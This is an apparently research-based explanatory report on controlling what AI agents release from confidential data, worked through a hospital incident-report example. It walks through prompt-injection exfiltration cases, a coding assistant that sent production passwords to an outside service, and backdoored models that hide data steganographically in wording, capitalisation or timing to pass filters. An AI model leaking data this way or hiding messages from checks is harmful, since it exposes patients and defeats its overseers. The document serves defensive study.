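# Letting AI agents release information from confidential data: redaction, summaries and checks on what leaves

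## How confidential information gets out through an AI system

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with little supervision. It reads files, queries databases, calls other programs and writes up what it finds. Hospitals, banks and public bodies hold large amounts of confidential data that would be useful to outsiders. An agent can use this data to produce something for release, such as a document with the names removed or an answer to a question. It is hard to ensure that the result reveals no more than the data's owner intended. Security researchers faced the same problem with ordinary programs half a century ago, and many of the ideas that engineers now apply to agents come from that time.

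Suppose a hospital group's AI agent holds 10,000 incident reports, in which staff describe falls, wrong doses, broken equipment and near misses, often naming patients and colleagues. A university researcher wants yes/no answers to some questions (such as whether an infusion pump failed on any children's ward last year), redacted copies of certain reports, and one summary of what tends to go wrong across all the reports.

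The *secure environment* is the set of systems in which the agent may read and process the reports. A *trust boundary* is a point where data passes between people or parts of a system that the hospital trusts to different degrees. There is one between the agent and the researcher, and another between the agent and any outside service it calls. A *release* is anything that leaves the secure environment, including error messages, refusals and the time an answer takes. If the agent answers questions about every ward but one, the researcher learns something about that ward from the refusal.

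*Redaction* removes or masks parts of a document and leaves the rest unchanged. *Sanitisation* is any change that makes material fit to release, including redaction, rewording, generalising and summarising. The *trusted computing base* consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. These parts are called "trusted" because the guarantee depends on them, whether or not they are reliable.

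### Three ways a model can leak

A model can leak confidential information by mistake, because someone manipulates it through its input, or because the model itself hides the information in its output. These causes need separate treatment because a safeguard that works well against mistakes may do nothing against manipulation or deliberate hiding.

Agents often leak confidential information even when nobody is attacking them. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, gave fifteen agents everyday requests in a simulated workspace of six apps, where information that belonged in the reply was mixed with information that did not. Twelve of the fifteen leaked in more than half of the 117 scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. The scenarios came from an automated search for situations where agents make mistakes, so the rates are better for comparing agents than for predicting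 leaks in daily use. Agents that were better at the task did not necessarily leak less. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything the task required in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%.

Agents seem to make mistakes more often when they have more material to handle, and the hospital's agent has 10,000 reports to process. In the simulated office tasks of *CI-Work* (2026), GPT-5 broke disclosure norms increasingly often and passed on less of what the recipient needed as the numbers of sensitive and necessary entries each rose from 1 to 12.

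An AI system can leak confidential information without showing any of it in the final answer. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, which draws on the security vendor NordLayer, describes an engineer who told a coding assistant to examine some proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file. It read the whole file, including production passwords, and sent the contents to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. Filtering the assistant's comments about the software would not have prevented the leak. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) argues more generally that a filter on the final answer could protect a chatbot's users, but an agent also exposes data in the queries it issues, the arguments it passes to tools, the notes it writes to memory and the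 messages it sends to other agents.

An attacker can also manipulate the model through *prompt injection*, which is text in the input that the model treats as an instruction although it came from someone with no right to give one. In the indirect form, the attacker doesn't interact with the system directly and only writes something that the model will later read. At the hospital, anyone who can file an incident report can do this. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to how language models work. Database software keeps instructions and data apart, which allowed programmers to fix SQL injection, an older vulnerability. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, without separating instructions from data. David C expects that developers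 can reduce the risk but may never remove it.

A leak safeguard in Microsoft's Copilot assistant applied only to the initial request, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Such a check may well catch an accidental leak in a single answer, but researchers at the security firm Varonis showed that an attacker could get past it by continuing to steer the session. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. Even rules that engineers write with attackers in mind can be too narrow. After a crafted email made ChatGPT leak mailbox data, OpenAI stopped the assistant from altering links before opening them. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) reports that a researcher at the security firm Radware then got data out using only links that the new rule allowed, and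 OpenAI had to fix that as well.

Finally, the model itself may be the source of the leak. Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanStego*, trained models to hide confidential material from their input in natural-looking text, where human readers can miss it. If a model tampered with in this way redacted the hospital's reports, it could remove every name and pass a proofreader's check for names, while still hiding confidential details in the wording for anyone who knows how to decode them.

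A defence that works well against manipulation may not prevent leaks that happen without it. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) built an agent that must commit to a complete plan before it reads any outside content. Software then checks the plan using labels that record how confidential and how trustworthy each piece of data is. Injection attacks succeeded in 0% of cases on one standard set of agent tasks and in 0.2% on a version that spans several requests. But Girrens and Wang explicitly exclude failures of the model's alignment that arise independently of information flow, as well as side channels beneath the trusted computing base. The protection also reduced the agent's baseline utility on the standard tasks from 53% to 29%.

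Security engineers can allow for all of these causes at once by treating the model as *untrusted*, which means only that their argument for the system's safety does not assume the model behaves correctly.

### What computer security had already worked out

It has long been known that controls designed for accidents may not stop attacks. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force that commercial systems could not withstand a malicious user because their designers had assumed a harmless environment: "the controls that do exist are there to contain accidents or errors."

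Anderson's remedy was the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that sits between programs and everything they might access, and checks each access against a list of what the user may do. It must be tamper-proof, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each program to its own memory but suspended the check for most of the operating system's own work on a program's behalf, so some accesses escaped it. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. A language model with billions of numerical weights is much further from meeting the size requirement, which is a strong reason not to make it the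 guard.

Anderson pointed out that when testers fail to break into a system, the only safe conclusion is that nobody knows how secure it is.

A reference monitor can decide whether a program may open a file. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) addresses what the program does with the contents afterwards. The *confinement problem* is how to stop a program that must read confidential data from passing it to anyone except its caller. Lampson calls the owner of the data the customer and the program that works on it the service. Here the hospital is the customer and the agent is the service. If a service does its job badly, the customer has the bad output as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

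Lampson listed ways a service might leak data. It could remember the data until the service's owner next calls, write it to a file, send it in a message, or encode some of it in the bill. It could also vary its load on the machine so that another program can read a signal from the slowdowns. Lampson sorted these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and *covert channels*, which pass information through a feature of the system that wasn't meant to carry it. In the hospital example, the agent's answer to the researcher corresponds to the bill, and the time it takes to answer corresponds to the load on the machine.

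Total isolation would stop the leaks, but Lampson judged it impractical because a program can hardly do anything without calling on the operating system. The alternative requires that any program the service calls be either trusted or confined, and that the customer determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer can do this for a bill, because the vendor can publish its prices and the customer can calculate the total. The hospital could likewise control timing by sending every answer at a fixed hour. But it cannot determine the text of a redacted report in advance, because if it knew exactly what the text should be, it would not need the agent.

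So for most useful outputs the hospital has to accept that some information could leak, and limit how much. Lampson also allowed for some leakage. He wrote that restricting the form of the bill cuts what it can carry to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that limiting the capacity of covert channels takes less effort than closing them. A yes/no answer that always arrives on schedule, with no option to refuse, carries at most one bit.

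What would it mean for nothing at all to get through? Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a definition, *noninterference*. Let w be any sequence of commands that the users of a system give, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees at the end of it. Now delete from w every command that came from a group of users G, and call the shorter sequence w′. The group G does not interfere with another group H if

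out(w, u) = out(w′, u)

for every sequence w and every user u in H. Put the staff who file incident reports in G and the researcher in H. The definition then demands that the researcher see exactly what they would have seen had nobody ever filed a report. That is an excellent guarantee, and it forbids all three of the outputs the researcher asked for.

Goguen and Meseguer cautioned that their approach does not deal with people who infer forbidden facts from information they are allowed to have. They also thought it unnecessarily dangerous to exempt "trusted processes" from the security policy, and preferred to state precisely what such a process may do. A hospital that lets its agent send out anything because the agent is good at redaction has created such an exemption.

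A *declassification* is a deliberate, controlled exception that lets information derived from confidential data leave. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands observe that some systems would be useless without one. For example, a statistics office has to publish the average of salaries it keeps secret. A login screen that rejects a guess also reveals that the guess was not the password.

The exception can be defined exactly. Suppose a program may reveal whether a secret number is odd or even, and nothing else. Then any two even numbers must produce the same output, and so must any two odd numbers. In the hospital example, if the policy permits only an answer to the question about infusion pumps, any two collections of reports for which the true answer is "yes" must produce the same release, including its timing. An agent that phrased its "yes" differently depending on which ward had the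 fault would violate the policy, even if its whole reply were true.

Sabelfeld and Sands say that rules for releasing information must cover who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when, as well as what may leave. In their example, a shop may reveal at most four digits of a card number with each purchase. The rule does not fix who picks the digits, so an attacker can ask for different ones each time and end up with the whole number. A researcher who can ask any yes/no questions could single out one patient in much the same way, by asking about ward, month and injury.

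### Trusting the model or limiting what its failure can do

The hospital can rely on the model to sanitise well, or it can use another safeguard to catch or limit the model's failures. Most practical designs do both, but it matters which one the guarantee depends on.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025), by researchers at Google, argues that a capable model could be relied on as a trusted third party between people who do not want to show each other their data. The model's input and output would be constrained, with explicit control of information flow and no memory between uses. (Lampson also required a confined program to be memoryless.) *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running such models inside trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas that hide their memory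 from the host machine and can prove which code they run. Further components would protect sensitive inputs. This approach is attractive because a model can handle tasks for which no practical cryptographic method exists. But proving that a particular model ran does not show that it removed what it should have. Where the hospital depends on the model's judgement for that, the model is part of the trusted computing base.

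The opposing view starts from the expectation that the model will sometimes fail. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* concludes that filtering inputs is not enough, and that developers should limit what manipulation can do even when an attack succeeds. David C likewise emphasizes deterministic safeguards, meaning ones that do not use a language model. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, applies this approach in a working system. Model output is outside the trusted computing base, and ordinary software decides which actions the agent may take and which recipients may get which data. Zhang claims only to control the actions and data flows that pass through the system, not to prevent prompt injection. The trusted computing base still includes the Python interpreter, the host's operating system and the person who approves a release, so removing the model does not by itself make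 it small enough to meet Anderson's requirement.

How much the hospital must trust the model depends on the type of output. For a yes/no question, a few lines of ordinary code can ensure that only "yes" or "no" leaves, and at a fixed time, whatever the model does, although the code cannot check whether the answer is true. A summary is much harder to control because no fixed rule can determine whether a sentence about an unusual accident would let a colleague recognise the patient. The hospital must therefore rely partly on the model, a human reader or both.

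The work on a release runs in roughly this order, and each early step leaves less for the later ones to catch:

1. Set the policy: what may leave, to whom, in what form and how often.
2. Limit the output to the narrowest form that still serves the researcher.
3. Sanitise whatever has to go out as text.
4. Attack the result, by trying to recover what the sanitising removed.
5. Control the agent's channels, including the ones it uses along the way.
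6. Check each proposed release with a component other than the model that wrote it.
7. Prove to the researcher that the release is correct, without showing them the reports.
8. Approve the release, or refuse it.

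## Deciding what may leave, and who might try to learn more

The hospital can test its written rule for the agent, the *release policy*, if the policy states each protected fact as a proposition, such as "patient X was treated at site Y". A tester then tries to determine from a release whether the proposition is true, and either succeeds or fails. "Remove all personal information" is a poor rule because two people could read the same redacted report and disagree about whether the agent had followed it.

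Writing propositions also shows that a secret is often a link between things that are not secret by themselves. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), a benchmark of what agents give away across sessions, grades answers by how much of such a link they disclose. The protected fact connects a user to a service, a site and a date. An answer that mentions none of these components gets A0, and one that mentions some without tying them to the user gets A1. An answer that ties the user to the service gets A2, one that also gives the site or the date gets A3, and one that gives the complete fact gets A4. A filter that looks for sensitive words could treat an A1 answer and an A4 answer alike, since both may contain the same words.

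The policy must also name the people it protects. In July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must share search data with competing search engines. A search query can reveal information about both the person who typed it and someone named in it. European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* explains that the duty to anonymise covers only the person who searched. What the query reveals about the other person may remain personal data. Similarly, an incident report can expose the patient, the nurse who gave the wrong dose and the colleague who reported the error.

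The remaining terms are the recipient, the purpose, the permitted form and the number of releases. They also set the conditions of the test. The recipient determines what a tester should be assumed to know already, and the number of releases determines how many the tester may combine.

### What a list of identifiers misses

A simpler policy lists the types of data to remove. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, offers such a list, called Safe Harbor, and HHS, the US health department, publishes guidance on it. The 18 types include names, places smaller than a state, every part of a date except the year, phone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs and any other unique number, characteristic or code. An organisation must remove these for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. Software can do much of this work, and an auditor can check the result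 item by item.

Suppose one of the hospital's reports reads: "In 2025 a patient who had fallen while repairing the chapel organ received ten times the prescribed dose of morphine." The sentence contains no name, exact date or identifying number, but anyone who knows the organ builder will recognise him and learn about the overdose.

Safe Harbor addresses this case through its catch-all and by requiring that the organisation have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS gives the examples of a record that lists a patient's occupation as former president of the state university and a record of an unusually large multiple birth that the press had covered. So a hospital that removed only the obvious identifiers would not comply. But applying these conditions takes judgement about what other people know, which a program that matches a list does not have.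 The knowledge condition is also narrow, because having read studies on re-identifying health records does not by itself give an organisation actual knowledge that a recipient would use those methods.

Other facts fall outside the list. Safe Harbor does not explicitly require hospitals to remove the names of staff, which appear throughout the hospital's reports. It also does not cover secrets that are not about people, such as a dispute with the maker of an infusion pump or a broken lock on the drug storeroom.

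HIPAA's alternative, Expert Determination, comes closer to a testable policy because it considers the recipient and some background knowledge. An expert must conclude, and document, that there is only a very small risk that an anticipated recipient could identify someone by combining the data with other reasonably available information. This standard still covers only identification, and once data meet either standard, the HIPAA privacy rule does not limit how often the organisation discloses them or to whom.

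### Three tests for anonymity

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, tests what someone could do with the data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set out three tests:

- *No record isolation:* the data contain no combination of values that is unique to one person. The report about the organ builder fails.
- *No linkage:* nobody can match a record to information about the same person held elsewhere. A local newspaper story about the fall would be enough to fail this test.
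- *No inference:* nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person. If the summary states that every patient who fell on ward 7 in May had received a wrong dose, a neighbour who knows that Mrs Hall fell there in May learns about her medication.

It is hard to decide which inferences a release may allow, because the researcher is supposed to learn something from it. A finding that sedatives make falls more likely supports a guess about any sedated patient, including patients whose records the hospital never held. The EDPB compares the release with one that the same process would produce from the same data without one patient's records. If a conclusion about that patient follows equally well from both releases, it comes from knowledge about people in general. If it follows only from the release that included the patient's records, it depends on those records and the release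 fails the test.

This is a much weaker requirement than noninterference, because the comparison leaves out one patient's records instead of every report. The hospital holds the originals, so it could run the comparison itself, but it would need many runs of each version because a language model may word a summary differently every time.

Passing all three tests is enough for the hospital to treat the data as anonymous, but failing one only means that it must analyse further. Redacted accident reports will usually need this further analysis, because almost any detailed account of an accident is unique and will fail the isolation test. The hospital must then ask whether anybody could identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used". The answer may differ between recipients. If a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute, the EDPB assesses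 them from the institute's perspective, but the hospital must still treat the excerpts it holds as personal data. The institute's means include any specialist it could easily hire. A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical safeguards, but the EDPB gives it less weight than a legal prohibition.

The guidelines were still a draft on 10 November 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The EDPB took comments on them until 30 October. The same briefing reports that the Council of the EU wants to keep the legal definition of personal data and add an article on pseudonymised data, where a code replaces the name. The Council's position also allows the same data to be personal for one organisation and not for another.

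### Who might try to learn more

*How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes an imagined attacker called the *motivated intruder*, a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder can use the internet, public records, press archives and AI chatbots, and may ask around or advertise for people with inside knowledge. (The ICO's guidance is under review following a 2025 change in the law.) A hospital can make the intruder more specific by writing down their goals, background knowledge, tools and access.

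*Goals.* An intruder may want to identify one particular person, such as a former partner, or anyone at all, as a researcher demonstrating a weakness would. The ICO asks organisations to consider motives, including curiosity and money. The EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motive, because motives are hard to establish and may change, and because people sometimes identify others by accident. The EDPB's caution seems right for incident reports, since a nurse could recognise a colleague in a redacted report without trying to identify anyone.

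In one of the ICO's examples, an employee uses background knowledge to work out that an absence statistic refers to a colleague on long-term sick leave. The ICO recommends starting with recorded information, since it is easier to establish what is on record than what people know. The hospital must also consider what its staff know, because those on duty saw the accidents happen.

The organisation releasing the information also has to decide how sure an intruder must be for an inference to count as a disclosure. The ICO does not count an educated guess, even if it is correct. The EDPB says the result must be accurate and certain enough for someone to pick the person out and treat them differently.

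The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification quicker and cheaper. In the Google case, Woodway Assurance (2026), a company engaged by Google, measured the time and cost involved by running a motivated-intruder test on search data prepared for sharing. Its testers collected public information about 98,501 named people and tried to find their searches. They succeeded for 0.094%, or about 93 people, at an average of three hours and €105 per match. Woodway noted that this rate was below its threshold of 0.47%, but that such low costs would not deter an attacker.

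The EDPB's draft treats a dataset as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, so a low average risk is not enough. However, Google's staff verified the matches, and a real intruder would not have that help. Woodway Assurance itself cautions that this kind of test cannot show that the risk is low for all users and every kind of access.

*Access.* A member of the public sees only the summary the hospital publishes. The researcher can do more because they choose the questions. Staff who file reports can plant inputs, which might be prompt injections or ordinary false reports. Suppose the agent may describe a type of accident only if at least ten reports mention it. Someone who knows of one real case could file nine false reports, and the real case would then appear in the summary. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026)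 covers both planted inputs and malicious study design. A staff member working with the researcher would be especially dangerous, because together they could plant reports and choose the questions.

### How harmless releases combine

Suppose the hospital never publishes a count below ten, and the researcher obtains these two figures a month apart:

| Patients who fell on ward 7 last year after a wrong dose | Count |
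|---|---|
| All ages | 13 |
| Under 90 | 12 |
| Difference: aged 90 or over | 1 |

Both published figures comply with the rule. But if the researcher knows that Mrs Hall was the only patient aged 90 or over who fell on the ward, the difference between the figures reveals that she had received a wrong dose. If both counts had been 13, the researcher would have learned that she had not. Yes/no answers can reveal the same thing. If the answer to "Did any patient fall after a wrong dose?" is yes and the answer to "Did any patient under 90 fall after a wrong dose?" is no, the researcher can infer that Mrs Hall did.

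The missing number may come from a document the hospital forgot about. In the EDPB's example, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that five of the six engineers are in one team and earn €480,000 in total, so anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. A release policy therefore has to account for everything the hospital has already released, including annual reports and answers to other researchers.

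*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) defines this kind of harm more generally. A chain of steps carries information out of the setting where someone shared it and hurts that person. Each step is acceptable by itself, and removing any one of them would have prevented the harm. A reviewer who looks at one step at a time will therefore approve them all. The problem is worse if every hospital in the group runs its own agent and none sees what the others have answered. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) examines such arrangements, and it grades how deeply a defending agent reasons by checking whether the reasoning covers indirect inferences and effects across agents.

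Adding random noise to the counts would hide a difference of one, but the hospital would still have to limit the number of answers. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the probability of any output, and a smaller value of its parameter ε means a tighter limit. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) gives an example in which each query has a strict ε of 0.05. With the simplest accounting, which adds up the ε values, the bound on disclosure risk passes 80% after 28 queries. The total ε is then 28 × 0.05 = 1.4, so an observer who began at even odds could become at most e^1.4 / (1 + e^1.4), or about 80%, certain. More exact accounting allows 51 or 96 queries before the bound reaches that level. The hospital's yes/no answers contain no noise, so they don't have even this protection.

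A kind of release that was safe last year may also become unsafe. The ICO describes a public authority that gave a researcher statistics on a programme's participants for three years running but refused in the fourth. By then the programme had fewer participants, a high-profile event had given people a reason to look for them, and press coverage had supplied more details to match.

### Who receives the information, and why

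*Beyond Disclosure* illustrates its definition with a person who tells a friend something in confidence. The friend mentions it at a dinner, and a guest repeats it to the person's employer. The words may be the same each time, but the employer was never meant to hear them. Under *contextual integrity*, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, this is wrong because information carries norms from the setting in which people shared it, and breaching those norms is a violation. Goel and Gurevych point out that passing on sensitive text is not enough to count as a violation.

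*PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five things that describe a flow in this theory: the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the *transmission principle* (the terms on which the information is shared). A ward can send its full report, with names, to the hospital's safety officer for investigation. Sending the same report to the patient's employer would be improper, even with half of it blacked out.

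The theory sets out what the hospital should specify, but the hospital must still decide which flows are proper, and people often disagree about that. In *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), annotators matched the intended labels for context-dependent redactions only 47.7% of the time. Leaving the decision to the model doesn't solve this, because models' judgements about these norms can shift with small changes in a scenario. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) instead proposes writing the norms into an explicit policy and enforcing it outside the model. It also assumes that limiting what reaches a model is more reliable than constraining what the model does afterwards. The hospital can apply this by giving the agent only the reports that a question concerns.

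The researcher will want to publish, and the hospital could hardly take a summary back once it is public. The hospital should therefore judge the summary as something anyone might read, and give the redacted reports only to people it can name.

### A policy for the hospital

The policy below applies these choices to the researcher's request. Another hospital might reasonably pick different numbers.

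| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Protected facts about people | For any patient, visitor or staff member: "X was treated at site Y", "X was present at incident Z", "X suffered, caused or reported incident Z", and any diagnosis or treatment of X. Learning that one of these is false also counts. |
| Protected facts about the hospital | Open disputes with suppliers, unannounced closures and unrepaired security faults. |
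| Recipients | The researcher and two named colleagues for answers and redacted reports; the public for the summary. |
| Purpose | Research on preventing accidents. No recipient may use the material to assess a person or pass on a redacted report. |
| Form and number | 20 yes/no answers, 50 redacted reports and one two-page summary. |
| Questions | The hospital approves all 20 together, before the agent reads any reports to answer them, and rejects pairs that differ only by a small group. A rejection thus depends on the wording and reveals nothing about the reports. |
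| Combination | Testers examine each release together with everything the hospital has published or sent to anyone before. |
| Pass mark | No tester can establish a protected fact with enough confidence to act on it. On the scale from A0 to A4, no release may reach A2 for any person. |
| Review | After a year, and sooner if there is press coverage, a relevant new dataset or a new recipient. |

The testers should play the following adversary:

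- **Goals:** to establish any protected fact, whether about a chosen person or about whoever is easiest to identify.
- **Background knowledge:** everything public, including news stories and the hospital's own statistics. Some testers also know what a colleague or relative would know, such as who was on the ward that night.
- **Tools:** the most capable AI models and agents on sale, with 30 hours and €1,000 for each target, roughly ten times what a match cost in Woodway Assurance's test.
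- **Access:** one tester reads only the public summary. A second sees every release and chooses the questions. A third can file up to 20 false reports beforehand and works with the second.
- **Out of scope:** breaking into the secure environment, which the hospital's security team tests separately.

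## Limiting how much an output can carry

The hospital can limit a leak without knowing anything about the model by limiting how many different outputs the researcher could receive. If the only possible outputs are "yes" and "no", a malicious model could use its choice to signal something unrelated to the question, such as whether a certain patient has died, but it could send only one of two messages.

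If the recipient can tell k possible outputs apart, one release carries at most log₂(k) bits, because it takes log₂(k) binary digits to name one of k possibilities. After n such releases, the recipient has seen one of kⁿ possible sequences, so the releases together carry at most log₂(kⁿ) = n × log₂(k) bits. This limit doesn't depend on how the model picks its output, so it holds whether the model makes a mistake, follows an injected instruction or hides data on purpose.

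The count of possible outputs has to include everything the recipient can observe. An agent that may answer yes, answer no, refuse or return an error message has four outputs, and silence is a fifth if the recipient was expecting a reply. Timing also counts, so a yes/no answer that can arrive in any minute of an hour has 2 × 60 = 120 distinguishable forms, which raises the limit from 1 bit to about 6.9 bits.

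### How much an output helps someone guess

The hospital wants to know whether somebody can work out a protected fact, but it can't tell this directly from a number of bits. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), connects the two by measuring how likely an observer is to guess a secret correctly in one try.

Let p(x) be the probability, before the release, that the secret has the value x. The best guess is the most probable value, so the chance of guessing correctly is

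V = maxₓ p(x)

Smith calls V the *vulnerability* of the secret. After seeing an output y, the observer can choose the best guess for that output. On average over the outputs, the chance of success becomes

V′ = Σ_y maxₓ p(y|x) p(x)

where p(y|x) is the probability of output y when the secret is x. This probability is never more than 1, so no term in the sum exceeds V. There are k terms, so V′ ≤ kV. One release multiplies the chance of a correct guess by k at most. The *min-entropy leakage* is log₂(V′/V), and it cannot exceed log₂(k). Smith proves that the leakage is exactly log₂(k) when the program always gives the same output for the same secret, all k outputs can occur and all values of the secret were equally likely beforehand.

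Suppose the researcher knows that one of 1,000 patients received an overdose and has no idea which. A guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. After one yes/no answer the chance is at most 2 in 1,000, and after five answers at most 32 in 1,000. Ten answers multiply it by up to 1,024, so the researcher could then identify the patient with certainty.

The factor k is an average over the possible outputs, and a single output can reveal much more. If the question is "Was it Mrs Hall?", a "yes" makes the researcher certain, while a "no" hardly helps. The average still comes to 2 in 1,000 because a "yes" is so unlikely.

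Many earlier definitions of leakage used Shannon entropy, which measures average uncertainty. Smith shows why this can mislead by comparing two programs that handle a secret number of 64 binary digits, with every value equally likely. The first program releases the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise outputs 1. The second always releases the last nine digits. By Shannon's measure, the first leaks about 8.2 bits and the second 9, so the first looks slightly safer. But the first gives away the entire secret one time in eight, while someone who sees the second's output has a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance of guessing the rest. The min-entropy leakage is about 61 bits for the first program and 9 for the second. For the same reason, a sanitiser that fully exposed one patient in eight and protected the rest could look acceptable by Shannon's measure.

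### From one answer to a page of text

The limits for some possible releases are as follows:

| Release | Possible outputs | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer, always on time | 2 | 1 |
| One answer chosen from four verdicts | 4 | 2 |
| The hospital's 20 yes/no answers | 2²⁰ | 20 |
| A form with 12 items and five options for each | 5¹² | 28 |
| 100 answers, each chosen from four verdicts | 4¹⁰⁰ | 200 |
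| A summary of 200 words, each from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000²⁰⁰ | 3,100 |

Fourteen bits are enough to identify any one of the hospital's 10,000 reports, and about 33 bits can single out one person among the world's eight billion. Encryption keys are commonly 128 bits long, so 100 answers with four possible verdicts each, which can carry up to 200 bits, could reveal a whole key.

The figure for the summary is a crude upper bound because it counts every sequence of 200 words, and nearly all of them are gibberish a reviewer would reject. If grammar and sense leave 16 plausible choices for each word, the limit falls to 4 bits a word, or 800 in total. If a strict editor leaves the model free to choose between two equally good synonyms only once in every four words, the summary can still carry 50 bits. A tampered model could use 33 of them to identify any living person and the other 17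 to describe what happened to that person, in a summary that is accurate and reads well. Meier and colleagues' experiments with tampered models show that this is a practical concern.

An honest summary uses this capacity for things the researcher is supposed to learn. But counting possible outputs cannot separate the wanted bits from the unwanted ones, and for free text the total is too large to be reassuring. A form is a useful compromise. For example, the agent might place each of 12 listed types of accident in one of five frequency bands. It could not use the form to report a type that nobody thought to list, which may be what the researcher most wants to find.

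### A model that may give only four answers

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a system in which a model reads private files but can return only True, False, Unsure or Error. The *prover* owns the files and the *verifier* wants to know something about them. The *auditor*, an agent that runs on a language model, reads the files and answers the verifier's questions. In the running example the hospital would be the prover and the researcher the verifier. An audit goes like this:

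1. The prover signs a ticket that sets the maximum number of questions, for instance 40, and how often the auditor may consult the files for each question, for instance 50 times.
2. The auditor starts inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose hardware proves to both sides which code is running.
3. The prover gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of every file. The auditor aborts if a file later fails to match, so the prover cannot swap files during the audit.
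4. The verifier, which is also an agent, breaks a broad question into narrow ones and sends them one at a time.
5. The auditor lists, searches and reads files, then returns one of the four verdicts without an explanation. A hard-coded filter blocks anything else.

The filter accepts the verdicts only in lower case. Otherwise, a model could mix capitals and small letters to write "true" in 16 ways and hide 4 bits in the capitalization.

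A session of 40 questions, each answered with one of four verdicts, can release at most 80 bits. Rowstron concludes that a verifier cannot extract a 256-bit key, which is right for a single session, but four sessions could release 320 bits. One session could be enough to endanger a 128-bit key, because someone who has 80 of its bits needs to try only 2⁴⁸ combinations (about 280 trillion) to find the rest, and computers can do that.

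The 80 bits cover only the verdicts, but response times can also carry information. In one of Rowstron's tests, answers to simple questions took between 16 and 126 seconds. A verifier who timed them to the second could distinguish 111 arrival times, which allows up to 6.8 more bits per answer, over three times what the verdict carries. Rowstron expects variable network delays to hide such signals. They would hide only small differences, and a tampered model could keep requesting files until an extra minute had passed. Rowstron suggests giving every answer the same response time but did not build this. The verifier also receives an encrypted log of the auditor's reasoning that only the prover can open. Unless the system pads the log to a fixed size, its length can carry information too.

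To find out whether such narrow answers are any use, Rowstron took the public code of 21 computer science papers and treated it as private. The verifier received each paper and had to settle five questions:

- Does the code implement what the paper describes?
- Is there good evidence that the code produced the paper's results?
- Does the code seem complete and tested?
- Is it of production or prototype quality?
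- Is its cryptography correct?

Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 narrow questions. The verifier answered yes to the first question for 18 of the 21 papers and to the second for 19, and Rowstron's own inspection supported the verifier's answers on the exceptions. Rowstron then repeated the audits with a wrong paper chosen at random, and the verifier correctly answered no to both questions in all 21 cases.

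The other three questions concern only the code, so the wrong paper should not have changed the answers, but 18 of those 63 answers changed between the two runs. Rowstron also gave the papers and the code to Gemini CLI, a coding agent with full access. Its answers differed from 11 of the original 105, all on these three questions. The agreement is fairly good, but both systems relied on a Gemini model and may share errors. In one case the verifier concluded that a codebase was complete and tested, although Gemini CLI found that its source files were empty skeletons. The system keeps no memory between the five questions, so it could not use its earlier finding that the code did not implement the paper.

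A few dozen verdicts can together reveal detailed information. The verifier worked out from one series of verdicts that a repository contained the Python part of a scheduling system but lacked the Linux kernel changes the system needed. Such detail makes the method useful to an auditor, but a hostile verifier could learn about private files in the same way.

The files' confidentiality depends on the hardware as well as the filter, but the experiments did not test the hardware. Rowstron's computer had no suitable TEE, so the prototype emulated one. The auditor also sent file contents to Google's remote Gemini model. The 80-bit limit applies only to what the verifier receives, and Google may see whole files. For the hospital, that would itself be a release. Running a small model inside the TEE would avoid this, but Rowstron judged small models much less capable.

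*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes reusing the four-verdict software without the TEE. The design is for checking AI agreements between rival states, which are unlikely to trust a commercial chip to keep out a foreign government. Each side runs the check on its own computers, and a result leaves only if they agree. A hospital and a university have less to fear from each other and could reasonably accept a TEE.

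### Pass or fail in nuclear warhead inspection

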